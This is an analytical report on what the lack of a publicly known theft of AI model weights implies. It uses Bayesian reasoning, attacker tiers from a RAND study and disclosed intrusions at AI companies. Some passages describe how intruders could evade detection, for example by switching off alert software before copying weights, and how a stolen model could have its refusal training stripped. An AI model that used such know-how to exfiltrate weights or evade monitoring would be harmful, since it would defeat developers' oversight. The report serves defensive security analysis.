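# What the absence of evidence says about whether AI model weights were stolen

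## What it means to say that no theft of AI model weights is known

Model weights are the numbers that training sets inside an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable models, keep their weights secret and sell access to the models instead. Many people would like a copy of the weights, from amateur hackers to foreign intelligence services. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading developer.

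There may be no known theft of AI model weights because thieves failed or never tried, or because one succeeded and kept quiet. The public record would look much the same in either case. How much to believe each explanation depends on how likely a theft was to begin with and how likely word of one was to get out. Nobody has measured either probability, but both can be estimated, and the estimates determine how much the lack of a known theft should lower the probability that one happened.

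### What a thief would take

A model's weights are billions of numerical parameters that represent its knowledge, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They are stored as one or more files. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights takes up about one terabyte at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive.

Model weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are the product of all that spending, including the money spent on computing time, data preparation and better methods. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats,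 points out that a thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

The developer also loses control over how a stolen copy is used. Anthropic has found, banned and reported accounts that were using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system the company oversees. A thief would run the copy on other machines, where the company could not monitor it, and could remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

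Estimates of how much a thief would gain differ a good deal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" for a country. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than one year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. If that is right, anyone content with last year's quality has no need to steal weights, and a thief would gain a lead of only months over open-weight models, though those months might still matter a great deal to a government in an AI race.

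Someone who steals model weights by copying the file leaves the original in place and unchanged, and the developer's service keeps running as before. The developer therefore cannot discover the theft by noticing that something is missing. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a log entry for the account that read the file or an unusual increase in data leaving the network, and it helps only if somebody keeps the records and reads them. The developer also cannot get the copy back or be sure how many further copies exist.

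"Theft" here means that a usable copy of the weights left the developer's control without permission. It excludes a break-in where the intruder reaches the machine holding the weights but takes nothing. It also excludes distillation, in which a competitor asks a model millions of questions through the developer's own service and trains another model on the answers, because this produces an imitation rather than a copy of the weights.

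### The record up to November 2026

Bengio and colleagues, who give the best single statement of the record, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This finding leaves out suspected thefts and any that companies and governments have kept to themselves. But in the same passage they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they recall other breaches at leading companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

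Since then there have been several intrusions but no confirmed theft of weights from a leading developer. In July 2026, three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in under 72 hours, using less than $3,000 of AI services, and reached the company's internal code repository. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) considers this alongside two October cases, an intrusion at Anthropic and an alleged hidden recorder in an OpenAI meeting room, and concludes that no model was touched in any of them. That is the outlet's reading of what the companies and investigators have made public. Even if it is correct, it shows only that people who got in through a web forum and sales software did not take weights, and it is little evidence about thieves who set out to steal them.

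The nearest thing to a counterexample is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 9 November 2026 the company confirmed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. 杨 (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that the intruders were after access tokens they could resell, so their access to the weights looks incidental.

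Because of this, the broader claim that nobody has ever stolen any weights is unreliable. The statement about leading developers still stands, because Fireworks hosts other companies' models, the weights were unfinished, and access alone doesn't prove that anyone took a usable copy.

In 2024, researchers at the security firm Wiz described how they had broken into three AI hosting platforms, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes one of them as saying they reached "millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code". Wiz reported the vulnerabilities to the platforms and published its work, and OpenAI paid the Hacktron researchers a bounty for theirs. Much of what the public knows about break-ins at AI companies comes from intruders who wanted them known, whereas someone who stole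 weights would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

### Four situations behind one phrase

"No known breach" can describe at least four states of affairs, and they ought to move an observer by very different amounts.

Perhaps no theft is known because nobody looked. A developer that keeps no record of who reads its weight files will have nothing to report whether or not its weights were stolen, so its silence isn't evidence either way. Outsiders can't easily tell which companies keep such records. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. But a company might watch its files closely without announcing it.

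It can also mean that somebody searched in a way that could not have found the theft. To the searchers, the result looks the same as if nothing had been stolen. The logs might go back only three months when the intruder came five months ago. Or the security team might have searched the company's own network when the weights were copied through a supplier. That route is realistic, since one of the October intrusions at Fireworks came through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Logs that are good enough to expose a careless employee may also fail to reveal a state intelligence service that has taken over an administrator's account and behaves as the administrator does.

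If a search would probably have found a theft but found nothing, that is evidence that no theft happened. A company can test its search by hiring a team to copy the files covertly and seeing whether its own staff notice. If the staff catch the team nine times in ten (an invented figure), logs that show no theft are evidence against one, at least by thieves who work the way the hired team does.

Finally, a company may have found a theft and not disclosed it because an investigation was under way, its lawyers advised against it, or it feared losing customers. A few people inside the company would know about the theft, but the public would have no more evidence of it than if nobody had detected it.

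One company can be in several of these positions at once. Its monitoring might be good enough to catch a lone criminal but useless against a well-funded intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* counts protection against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Whether a company has looked properly for theft therefore depends on which attacker it was looking for.

### Reading a company's sentence

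Suppose a company writes, after an intrusion, that it has "no evidence that weights were accessed". If this is true, the company is not hiding a theft it has discovered. "Accessed" also covers copying, since nobody can copy a file without reading it. But "no evidence" is weak, because a company that checked every log and a company that has no logs could both truthfully write the same sentence. It leaves open whether anyone looked, and whether a search could have found anything.

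Real incident notices need the same careful reading. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says "We have found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models". Tampering means altering, and anyone may download a public model, so the sentence has no bearing on whether somebody copied private weights. The company was also still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. After the October intrusion into Anthropic's business systems, Infobae reported, the company stated flatly that nobody had reached the weights, but said only that it had no sign of anyone else using the same flaws. Unlike the first statement, which is about what happened, the second is only about what the company has seen.

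A report that no theft has been detected may not hold for long, as the Fireworks case shows. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October, and its initial disclosure reported no detected access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. A month later it confirmed access to both. A second intrusion followed on 24 October, and if the models were exposed then, the first notice was correct when Fireworks wrote it but out of date about two weeks later. The Bloomberg account in Claims Journal instead ties the models to the early-October breach, which would mean the first search missed the access. The difference hardly matters to anyone who relied on the October notice. In either case, such a report holds only for one date and one search, and Fireworks' investigation was still open in November.

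A company that says it knows of no theft could make that claim more credible by stating which systems its logs cover, how far back they go, and how often its staff caught a test team that tried to take the weights. An outsider could then begin to judge how likely the company was to notice a real theft.

### Whose silence

"Known" also needs a knower. Three observers matter, and they see different things.

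The developer sees its own logs, network traffic and staff behaviour, but almost nothing of the thief's side. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. A government with intelligence sources may be able to read the thief's messages, or hear from an informant that a foreign laboratory is running a model it did not train. But the government cannot see the developer's logs unless the developer shares them, and it may keep a discovery secret to protect its source. So either the developer or the government could know of a theft that the other has missed.

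The public sees what the developer and the government release, together with leaks, court cases and anything the thief does in the open. The developer and the government soon know whatever the public knows, because they can read the newspapers. A theft is therefore at least as likely to be known inside the company as outside it, and finding no sign of theft inside the company is better evidence that none happened than finding no press reports of one. A security chief with excellent monitoring may have good reason to believe that no weights were stolen, but a newspaper reader who trusts the same monitoring still has to ask whether the security chief would have told anyone about a theft.

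The Fireworks case shows the gap, because several of its dates are public. Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened, 24 October, according to 杨. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, heard of an incident on 2 November and learned four days later that the intruders might have reached customer data. Fireworks published its notice on 9 November, sixteen days after it detected the intrusion, though its investigators may have spent much of that time working out what the intruders had reached. No spy service was involved, and the company did go public.

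### What has to be estimated

From here on, "silence" means that a particular observer has seen no sign of theft by a particular date. Turning silence into a probability requires six quantities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | starting probability | the probability of a theft before taking the silence into account |
| v | visibility | the chance that the observer would know of a theft by now, had one happened |
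| d | notice rate | the chance that the developer itself discovers a theft |
| r | outside exposure | the chance that the thief's conduct or a third party brings a theft to light |
| a | announcement rate | the chance that a theft the developer has discovered becomes public |
| f | false alarm rate | the chance of seeing signs of theft when there was none |

How much an observer can conclude from the absence of a known theft depends mostly on how visible a theft would be to that observer. Visibility to the public has to be calculated from d, r and a, because the public learns of a theft either when the developer notices it (d) and the news gets out (r), or when something outside the company exposes it (a).

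This report first explains the rule for learning from the absence of reported thefts, which determines how each number is used. It then covers the starting probability of a theft and the three chances that determine whether the public would learn of one. These are, in order, the chance that the developer notices, that the thief makes a mistake, and that the news gets out. Combining these numbers gives the probability of a hidden theft, meaning one that happened without the observer knowing. The report then adjusts that probability for the passing of time and the number of developers a thief could choose from. It works through the arithmetic using an example with three kinds of thief, whose inputs are invented because real ones do not exist.

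## How silence changes the probability of a theft

To learn anything from silence, an observer has to work out how common hidden thefts are among the developers that show no sign of one, which is easiest to do by counting.

### Counting a thousand developers

Imagine 1,000 developers that look alike to the observer. They stand for the different ways events might have gone at one real company. Suppose thieves took the weights of 200 of them, so the starting probability p is 20%. Suppose also that the observer would know about half of those thefts by now, so the visibility v is 50%, and that there are no false alarms. (All of these numbers are invented, as are the other values of p, v and f in this section.)

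The observer learns of 100 thefts, and the other 100 stay hidden. The 800 developers that lost nothing are also silent, so 100 of the 900 silent developers have lost their weights. Someone who knows only that a developer is silent should therefore lower the probability of a theft there from 20% to 11.1%.

False alarms slightly raise the probability that a silent developer had its weights stolen. If 5% of the 800 developers that lost nothing show signs of theft anyway, perhaps because a hacker falsely claims to have their weights, 760 of them remain silent. The 100 developers with hidden thefts then make up 11.6% of the 860 silent developers.

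The same count works with letters. A share p of the developers had a theft, and a share 1−v of those thefts stayed hidden, so hidden thefts make up p(1−v) of the total. A share 1−p had no theft, and a share 1−f of those gave no false alarm. The silent developers are these two groups together, so:

probability after silence = p(1−v) / [p(1−v) + (1−p)(1−f)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation. Here the observation is that nothing has turned up. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, the philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011) derives the general rule from the definition of conditional probability, which says that the probability of one thing given another is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the second. In his example, a card player glimpses a card and sees only that it is red. The chance that it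 is the ace of hearts is 1/52 divided by 1/2, or 1 in 26. In the theft formula, the top line is the probability of a theft and silence together, and the bottom line is the probability of silence.

### The odds form

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of a theft are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the hidden thefts by the silent developers that lost nothing gives:

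odds after silence = odds before silence × (1−v) / (1−f)

With v at 50% and f at zero, the multiplier is one half, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 8. That is a probability of one in nine, or 11.1%, the same as before.

The multiplier doesn't depend on p, so two people who disagree about how likely a theft was to begin with can still agree on how much the silence should change their odds. If both accept that v is 50%, someone who started at 5% and someone who started at 50% should each halve their odds.

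Setting f to zero makes silence look as reassuring as it can for a given v, because false alarms shrink the denominator and raise the multiplier. The difference is small when false alarms are rare. With f at 5%, the multiplier in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.53. For the public, f is probably close to zero if only a confirmed theft counts as a sign, since a company has little reason to confirm a theft that never happened. Inside a company, f depends on what the security team treats as a sign, and it could be large if every automatic alert about an unusual file transfer counts.

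The odds form also makes it easy to count the same silence more than once. An observer who multiplies once because the company has announced nothing, and again for each newspaper that has reported nothing, will soon reach a tiny probability of theft. But if the newspapers depend on the company for their information, their silence adds almost nothing to the company's own. A second multiplication is justified only if the second source could have learned of a theft that the first missed or kept secret, and then only to that extent.

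### Why the probability can stay high

The table gives the probability of a theft after silence for three starting probabilities and three levels of visibility, with f at zero.

| Starting probability (p) | v = 10% | v = 50% | v = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

If visibility is low, silence barely changes the probability. Everyone in the first column ends up close to where they started, because they would not have heard about nine out of ten thefts. The result can also be high because the starting probability was high. Someone who starts at 50% and would have heard about nine out of ten thefts still ends up at 9.1%, almost twice the starting probability in the top row.

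With no false alarms, silence halves the starting probability p when visibility v, the share of thefts the observer would have heard of, equals 1/(2−p). The required visibility is 51% for a starting probability of 5%, 56% for 20%, and 67% for 50%. Silence therefore cannot halve any starting probability for an observer who would have heard of fewer than half of all thefts.

When visibility is already high, small improvements make silence much stronger evidence that no theft occurred. Raising v from 90% to 99% cuts the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.01, and the 9.1% in the bottom corner of the table falls to 1%. By comparison, raising v from 10% to 50% cuts the multiplier only from 0.9 to 0.5. A security team that already detects most thefts therefore gains more reassurance from closing its last gaps than a careless company gains from its first basic logs, though the careless company may well prevent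 more thefts.

The probability of a theft after silence depends on the observer, because v differs between observers. If a security chief would know of 90% of thefts and a newspaper reader of 50%, and both start with a 20% probability that a theft happened, then after hearing nothing the chief should lower that to 2.4% and the reader to 11.1%.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

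The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to contradict the reasoning above. Stephens quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, who used it in 2002 when discussing why United Nations inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who conclude that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has found any.

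Stephens argues that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. He defines "evidence of absence" as an observation that lowers the probability that something exists, and he shows that a failed search does this under three conditions. The searcher must not have been certain beforehand that the thing exists. The sign they looked for must be more likely if the thing exists than if it doesn't, which Stephens calls the Genuine Evidence condition. And the searcher must account for everything else they know.

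For thefts, the Genuine Evidence condition means that v is greater than f. Then 1−v is smaller than 1−f, so the multiplier is below one and the odds fall. This holds for any starting probability except 0% or 100%.

Stephens illustrates his third condition with bear tracks. Fresh snow without tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend staying there covers up any bear tracks, and the person inside knows this, the smooth snow tells that person nothing. It would be smooth whether or not a bear came, so v equals f and the multiplier is exactly one. The multiplier is also one for someone who sees no tracks because they never look outside, and for a developer that sees no sign of theft because it keeps no record of who reads its weight files.

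Some defenders of the motto may only mean that silence cannot prove absence. Stephens accepts this, and under the formula the probability of theft after silence reaches zero only if v is 100%. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whom Stephens discusses, set out the logically valid version of the argument: if it were true, I would have evidence of it; I have none; so it is false. The first premise means that v is 100%, which no company could honestly claim about a thief with the resources of a state.

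Doctors use the same motto for a different reason. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned against calling a clinical trial "negative" because it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments, since many trials are too small to detect a real difference. They cite a review of 71 trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979, none with a significant result. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments.

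One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, a drug called octreotide and a procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If one treatment had been better by the margin they considered worthwhile, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. It found no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

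In the terms used here, v was 5%. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time, so f was also about 5%. The multiplier is therefore 0.95 divided by 0.95, or one, which means the trial gave no evidence that the treatments were equally good.

Silence from many weak tests can mislead in the same way. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five showed a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognize the benefit because most of the individual trials had seemed to show nothing. The right method was to ask how large a benefit each trial could have detected, instead of counting the trials without a significant result.

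Nine years later the mistake was still common. In an editorial with the same title, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Alderson (2004) repeated the warning that small studies may miss important differences. Altman and Bland (2004) replied in a letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, which pointed to a paper in the same issue of the journal. The paper's researchers had concluded that removing children's adenoids was not effective against ear infections, but their results were compatible with an 18-point reduction in risk.

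Stephens and the statisticians don't really disagree. Stephens proves that silence after a genuine search lowers the probability, and he says explicitly that his proof doesn't show by how much. The statisticians' examples are searches with so little chance of success that silence barely lowered the probability.

Stephens also cites the philosopher Elliott Sober, who asked the same question about fossils. Suppose nobody has found a fossil intermediate between two living species. If the two share an ancestor, intermediate animals existed, but very few animals leave fossils and people have dug up only some of those. The missing fossil is therefore extremely weak evidence against a common ancestor, and the evidence for common ancestry easily outweighs it.

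Not everyone thinks probabilities are the best way to understand such cases. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* criticises the view that absence counts as evidence when researchers would strongly expect to find something. Scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they thought they were unlikely to find any. Brewer thinks they are right to do so, because the gap gives them a way to investigate the assumptions connected to their hypothesis. The objection is weaker against the formula here, which only needs v to be higher than f. But Brewer's practical point applies to weight theft, where finding nothing is a good reason to investigate whether the logs were running and who could have altered them, even when it barely changes the probability of a theft.

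### How historians argue from silence

Historians have to interpret silence more often than most people because few documents survive from much of the past. When a writer doesn't mention an event, some historians conclude that it never happened. They call this the argument from silence.

In *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, the philosopher Zachary Milstead gives a modern example from the biblical scholar Bart Ehrman. The Gospel of Mark does not describe Jesus as existing before his birth, and Ehrman argues that its author can't have believed that Jesus did: "Surely if this author believed in either view, he would have mentioned it". "Surely" is Ehrman's estimate of v. He may be right, but his argument is only as strong as that estimate.

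Milstead describes a more careful way to make the estimate, from another philosopher, Timothy McGrew. McGrew asks how likely the writer was to notice the event if it happened, how likely they were to record it if they noticed, and how likely the record was to survive and reach modern historians if they made one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an approximate value for v (strictly a minimum, since word of the event might have survived some other way).

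Multiplying the probabilities often shrinks the result faster than people expect. If each answer is 90%, v is 73%, and silence lowers the probability of an event that a historian thought 50% likely to 21%. If each answer is 67%, v is only 30%, and the probability falls only to 41%. In the second case, a writer's silence is weak evidence even though the writer would probably have noticed the event, would probably have written it down, and the book would probably have survived.

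Milstead applies the method to a longer chain. In the nineteenth century, Walter Richard Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because Eusebius, a later church historian who usually listed such things, never mentions Papias referring to them. Cassels concluded that the two Gospels did not yet exist or had no authority at the time. J. B. Lightfoot objected that Cassels took Papias to be ignorant of a book because Eusebius does not report him mentioning it. For us to learn of a reference, Papias had to notice the books, write about them and have his writing survive, and then Eusebius had to do the same with what Papias wrote.

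If all six probabilities are 95%, a historian who started out 50% confident that Cassels was right would become 79% confident. If all six are 60%, the historian's confidence rises only to about 51%. Milstead thinks each man had an 80% to 95% chance of noticing whether the Gospels had authority, but he still finds that the argument needs much more support.

News of a stolen model would usually reach the public through a similar chain of steps, with more steps if the theft happened at a supplier. If there are four steps and each has a 90% chance of working, v is about 66%, not counting thefts that become known through the thief's own actions.

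Milstead quotes John Lange, who wrote in 1966 that it may be impossible to find the probabilities in an argument from silence, because the event may be the only one of its kind. Lange thought historians had to rely on their hunches. The problem is at least as serious for weight theft, because nobody has a record of many such thefts from which to calculate what fraction came to light.

Milstead suggests trying the highest and lowest values of the visibility, v, that a reasonable person could defend and comparing the results. If the starting probability of theft is 20%, it falls to 18.4% when v is 10% and to 2.4% when v is 90%. With a range that wide, the silence doesn't settle much, and more information about v would be useful. Showing that v is at least 50% would lower the top of the range to 11.1%.

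### Silence as the sign of a clever thief

Some people make the opposite error and treat silence as evidence that a theft did happen. They reason that only a very skilled thief could have taken the weights unnoticed, so the lack of any trace points to such a thief.

If an alarm raises the probability of a theft, silence must lower it. In a group of 1,000 developers, let 20% have had their weights stolen (p), 50% of thefts trigger an alarm (v), and 5% of developers without a theft have a false alarm (f). Of the 140 developers with alarms, 100 have had a theft, or 71%. Of the 860 without alarms, 100 have had a theft, or 11.6%. The average of the two percentages, weighted by group size, must be the original 20%, because the two groups together contain all 1,000 developers and all 200 thefts.

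The proof is the same for any numbers. The starting probability equals:

(chance of an alarm × probability of theft after an alarm) + (chance of silence × probability of theft after silence)

The chances of an alarm and of silence add up to 100%, so the starting probability of a theft is the average of the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It must therefore lie between them, and if an alarm would raise the probability, silence must lower it. Anyone who knew in advance that either outcome would make them more worried should already be more worried.

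Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later Chief Justice of the United States, made a famous version of this mistake during the Second World War. In testimony printed in *National Defense Migration* (1942), the record of a congressional committee's hearings, he argued that the lack of sabotage in California was itself a reason to expect it. Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren* dates the testimony to 21 February 1942. Two days earlier, according to a history on the National Park Service website, President Roosevelt had signed Executive Order 9066, which allowed military commanders to exclude anyone from designated areas. The army used it to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

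Warren told the committee that many people took the absence of sabotage in California since the war began as a sign that none was planned. He called this absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed enemy agents were holding back so that they could strike all at once, as Japan had at Pearl Harbor. The committee's chairman suggested that the agents "would be fools to tip their hands now", and Warren agreed, saying that small acts of sabotage would have put the authorities on their guard and ruined the larger plan.

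If somebody had blown up a California power line in January 1942, Warren would almost certainly have called it evidence of a sabotage campaign. If so, by the proof above, the lack of any explosion had to count against a campaign, at least a little.

The best defence of Warren is that saboteurs waiting for a signal would have done nothing in February, so the month would have been quiet whether there were many of them or none. But that makes v close to zero, which supports the conclusion that the quiet was no comfort, but not that it was ominous. The quiet would be ominous only if small acts of sabotage were less likely with a secret plan than without one, perhaps because a disciplined organisation would have restrained hotheads who would otherwise have acted alone. In that case, a burning warehouse would have been evidence against a secret plan, and Warren never said so.

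Warren's theory also made a prediction that people could already check. He agreed with the chairman that sabotage would come at the same time as an attack, and Japan had attacked Hawaii on 7 December 1941. The House Select Committee Investigating National Defense Migration (1942) attached to its report of 19 March telegrams from Hawaii about the absence of sabotage there on that day and afterwards. If saboteurs were waiting for an attack, they should have been visible then, so the absence of sabotage in Hawaii was far better evidence than its absence in California. Hawaii was a different place, but Warren's argument rested on his belief that the Axis powers used the same method everywhere.

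Warren applied the same reasoning to a second silence. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversive activity or disloyalty. All of them said no. Warren found this "almost unbelievable" because German and Italian residents did come forward. He didn't mention that Japanese residents might have had nothing to report, which would have produced the same answers.

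Warren probably held his belief first and then interpreted the silence to fit it. An essay on the history site Bunk quotes him warning about fifth-column activity, meaning secret work for an enemy from inside the country, in the spring of 1941, before the United States was at war. At the hearing, he said the Axis powers had "unquestionably" planned such activity for California. Someone who is 99% sure of a plot, and who would see signs of a real one half the time, is still 98% sure after seeing none. Someone who is 100% sure cannot learn anything from silence, which is why Stephens requires the searcher to start with some doubt.

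Silence lowers the probability that anyone stole the model weights, but the clever-thief argument is partly right. Silence makes careless thieves less likely, so if a theft did happen, the thief was probably more careful than an observer would have guessed beforehand. Silence can even slightly raise the probability of a theft by one especially quiet thief, because it counts against the noisier ones.

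### When silence really is bad news

Silence raises the probability of a theft in one case, when v is lower than f, because the multiplier is then above one. For example, if p is 20%, v is 10% and f is 30%, then 200 of the 1,000 developers had a theft, and 180 of those are silent. Of the 800 with no theft, 560 are silent. The probability of a theft among the silent developers is therefore 180 in 740, or 24.3%, up from 20%. The proof still holds, because an alarm in this case lowers the probability of a theft to 7.7%, or 20 of the 260 developers with alarms.

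A theft normally can't make alarms rarer. If the ordinary false alarms continue during a theft, and the theft has an additional chance s of setting off an alarm itself, then v is f + (1−f)s, which is never less than f. The multiplier simplifies to 1−s, so the false alarm rate doesn't affect it. Silence can raise the probability of a theft only if the theft interferes with the ordinary alarms.

An intruder who takes over the system that collects security records could make silence a sign of theft. For example, a company's software might raise an alert about its weight files in 30% of months without a theft, perhaps because researchers keep moving large files around. If intruders usually switch off the alerts before copying the weights, there might be an alert in only 10% of months with a theft. A month without alerts would then make a theft more likely.

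The company can remove the exception by checking that the alert software is still working. The software could send a short message every minute, and the security team could treat a missing message as an alarm. An intruder who switched off the alerts would then set off that alarm. If the messages kept arriving and there were no alerts, the silence would make a theft less likely, as usual, unless the intruder could also fake the messages.

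Thieves can produce the same effect by choosing their targets. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 developers monitor their weights, and thieves mostly avoid them, stealing from 25 of the monitored developers and 225 of the others. The monitored developers notice 60% of thefts and have false alarms in 20% of cases where no theft occurred, while the others never see any evidence. Across all 1,000 developers, the share of thefts noticed (v) is 6% and the false alarm rate (f) is 12.7%, so silence raises the probability of a theft from 25% to 26.4%.

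An outsider who can't tell which companies monitor their weights should accept that result, but anyone who can tell should calculate the probability separately for monitored and unmonitored companies. Silence lowers the probability from 5% to 2.6% at a monitored company and leaves it at 45% at an unmonitored one.

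## Choosing a starting probability from what is known about attackers

Silence can only revise a probability that an observer already holds, and the 20% used so far for the starting probability p was invented. Nobody can look up the true value. An observer can still do better than a bare guess by asking two smaller questions, whether anyone made a serious attempt on the weights and whether that attempt worked:

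chance of theft = chance of a serious attempt × chance that it succeeds

The probability that somebody tries to steal the weights depends on what they would gain, the money and effort required, and how much they fear being caught, while the probability that they succeed depends on their skill and the developer's defences. Both probabilities vary so much between a criminal gang and an intelligence service that a single average would describe neither attacker, so it is better to multiply the two probabilities separately for each kind of attacker and then add up the results.

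### What counts as an attempt

In 2019 a group believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service planted a backdoor (a hidden way in) in software updates from the company SolarWinds. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at the American research organisation RAND, describes the operation in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. About 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor. The intruders went further in only about 200 of them, which they chose for their value, and controlled each of those intrusions by hand.

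SolarWinds can be counted as 18,000 attempts or as about 200. Either count works if the success rate is calculated from the same count. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer faces 100 half-hearted attempts in three years, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching the weights. The chance that at least one works is 9.5%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of one determined campaign, which would have a 20% chance of working. The chance of theft is then 10%. Combining the certainty that somebody is trying with the determined attacker's 20% chance of success would wrongly give 20%.

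A serious attempt here means an operation by someone who sets out to take the weights and keeps working at it. The chance of success covers the whole operation, including second and third tries. If it covered only one try, a 20% chance of theft would rise to 49% over three independent tries.

### Five tiers of attacker

The most widely used ranking of attackers comes from a 2024 RAND study by Nevo and his colleagues on protecting model weights. The ranking has five tiers, defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

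| Tier | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
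| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND team matched the tiers with five security levels. A developer at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to tier 3. For that level, the team recommended keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, running a programme against disloyal insiders and hiring outside experts to attempt a theft. Stopping attackers from higher tiers requires more drastic measures, such as physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, or building hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights. The team judged in 2024 that no developer could yet protect its weights against tier 5, and that doing so would take years.

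Developers have tightened their security since then. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that by spring 2025 Anthropic had an in-house security team and was sweeping its offices for listening devices. Attackers have improved too. The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI fits tier 2 in budget and tier 1 in schedule. The researchers were skilled professionals and didn't reach any weights, but they had AI tools that were not available when RAND defined its tiers.

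It is hard to tell how far such tools have moved the boundaries. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models to attack real organisations. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try a great many of them. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks this undermines the usual strategy of layering several imperfect defences, because a tireless attacker will find a combination of gaps that gets through every layer. He also calls the danger "more hypothetical than realized" so far, and says AI could help defenders fix the default passwords and missing login checks that most major intrusions have relied on.

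### Using the record only once

The most common error in choosing p is to base it on the record of known thefts. An observer who sets p low because nobody is known to have stolen a leading developer's weights, and then lowers it again by applying the rule for silence, counts the same evidence twice.

In the earlier count of 1,000 developers, silence lowered the probability from 20% to 11.1%. An observer who uses 11.1% as a new starting probability and counts the same silence again gets 5.9%, and counting it a third time gives 3.0%, even though there is no new evidence.

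To avoid this, the observer can imagine someone who knows all about the attackers and the developer's defences but has been cut off from any news about whether a theft came to light. The starting probability is the one that person would give. They may use everything known about motives, security and thefts from other companies. They may also use break-ins at AI developers that did become public, including Hacktron's, because these are known events rather than an absence of news.

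Expert opinion needs sorting in the same way. An expert who is asked in November 2026 whether someone has already stolen a leading model will normally have taken the absence of evidence into account. Their answer can serve as a check on the final result, but using it as the starting probability p would count the absence of evidence twice. A forecast that the expert made three years earlier about the same period doesn't have this problem.

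### Who would want to try

Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that China's reasons for stealing AI had until recently been limited, but that this was changing because the best models had begun to give a practical advantage in hacking. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos, was not on general sale, and Lohn thought China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. The developers were also more attractive targets because they knew of thousands of newly found software flaws that nobody had yet fixed, although an intruder who came for the flaws might have no interest in the weights.

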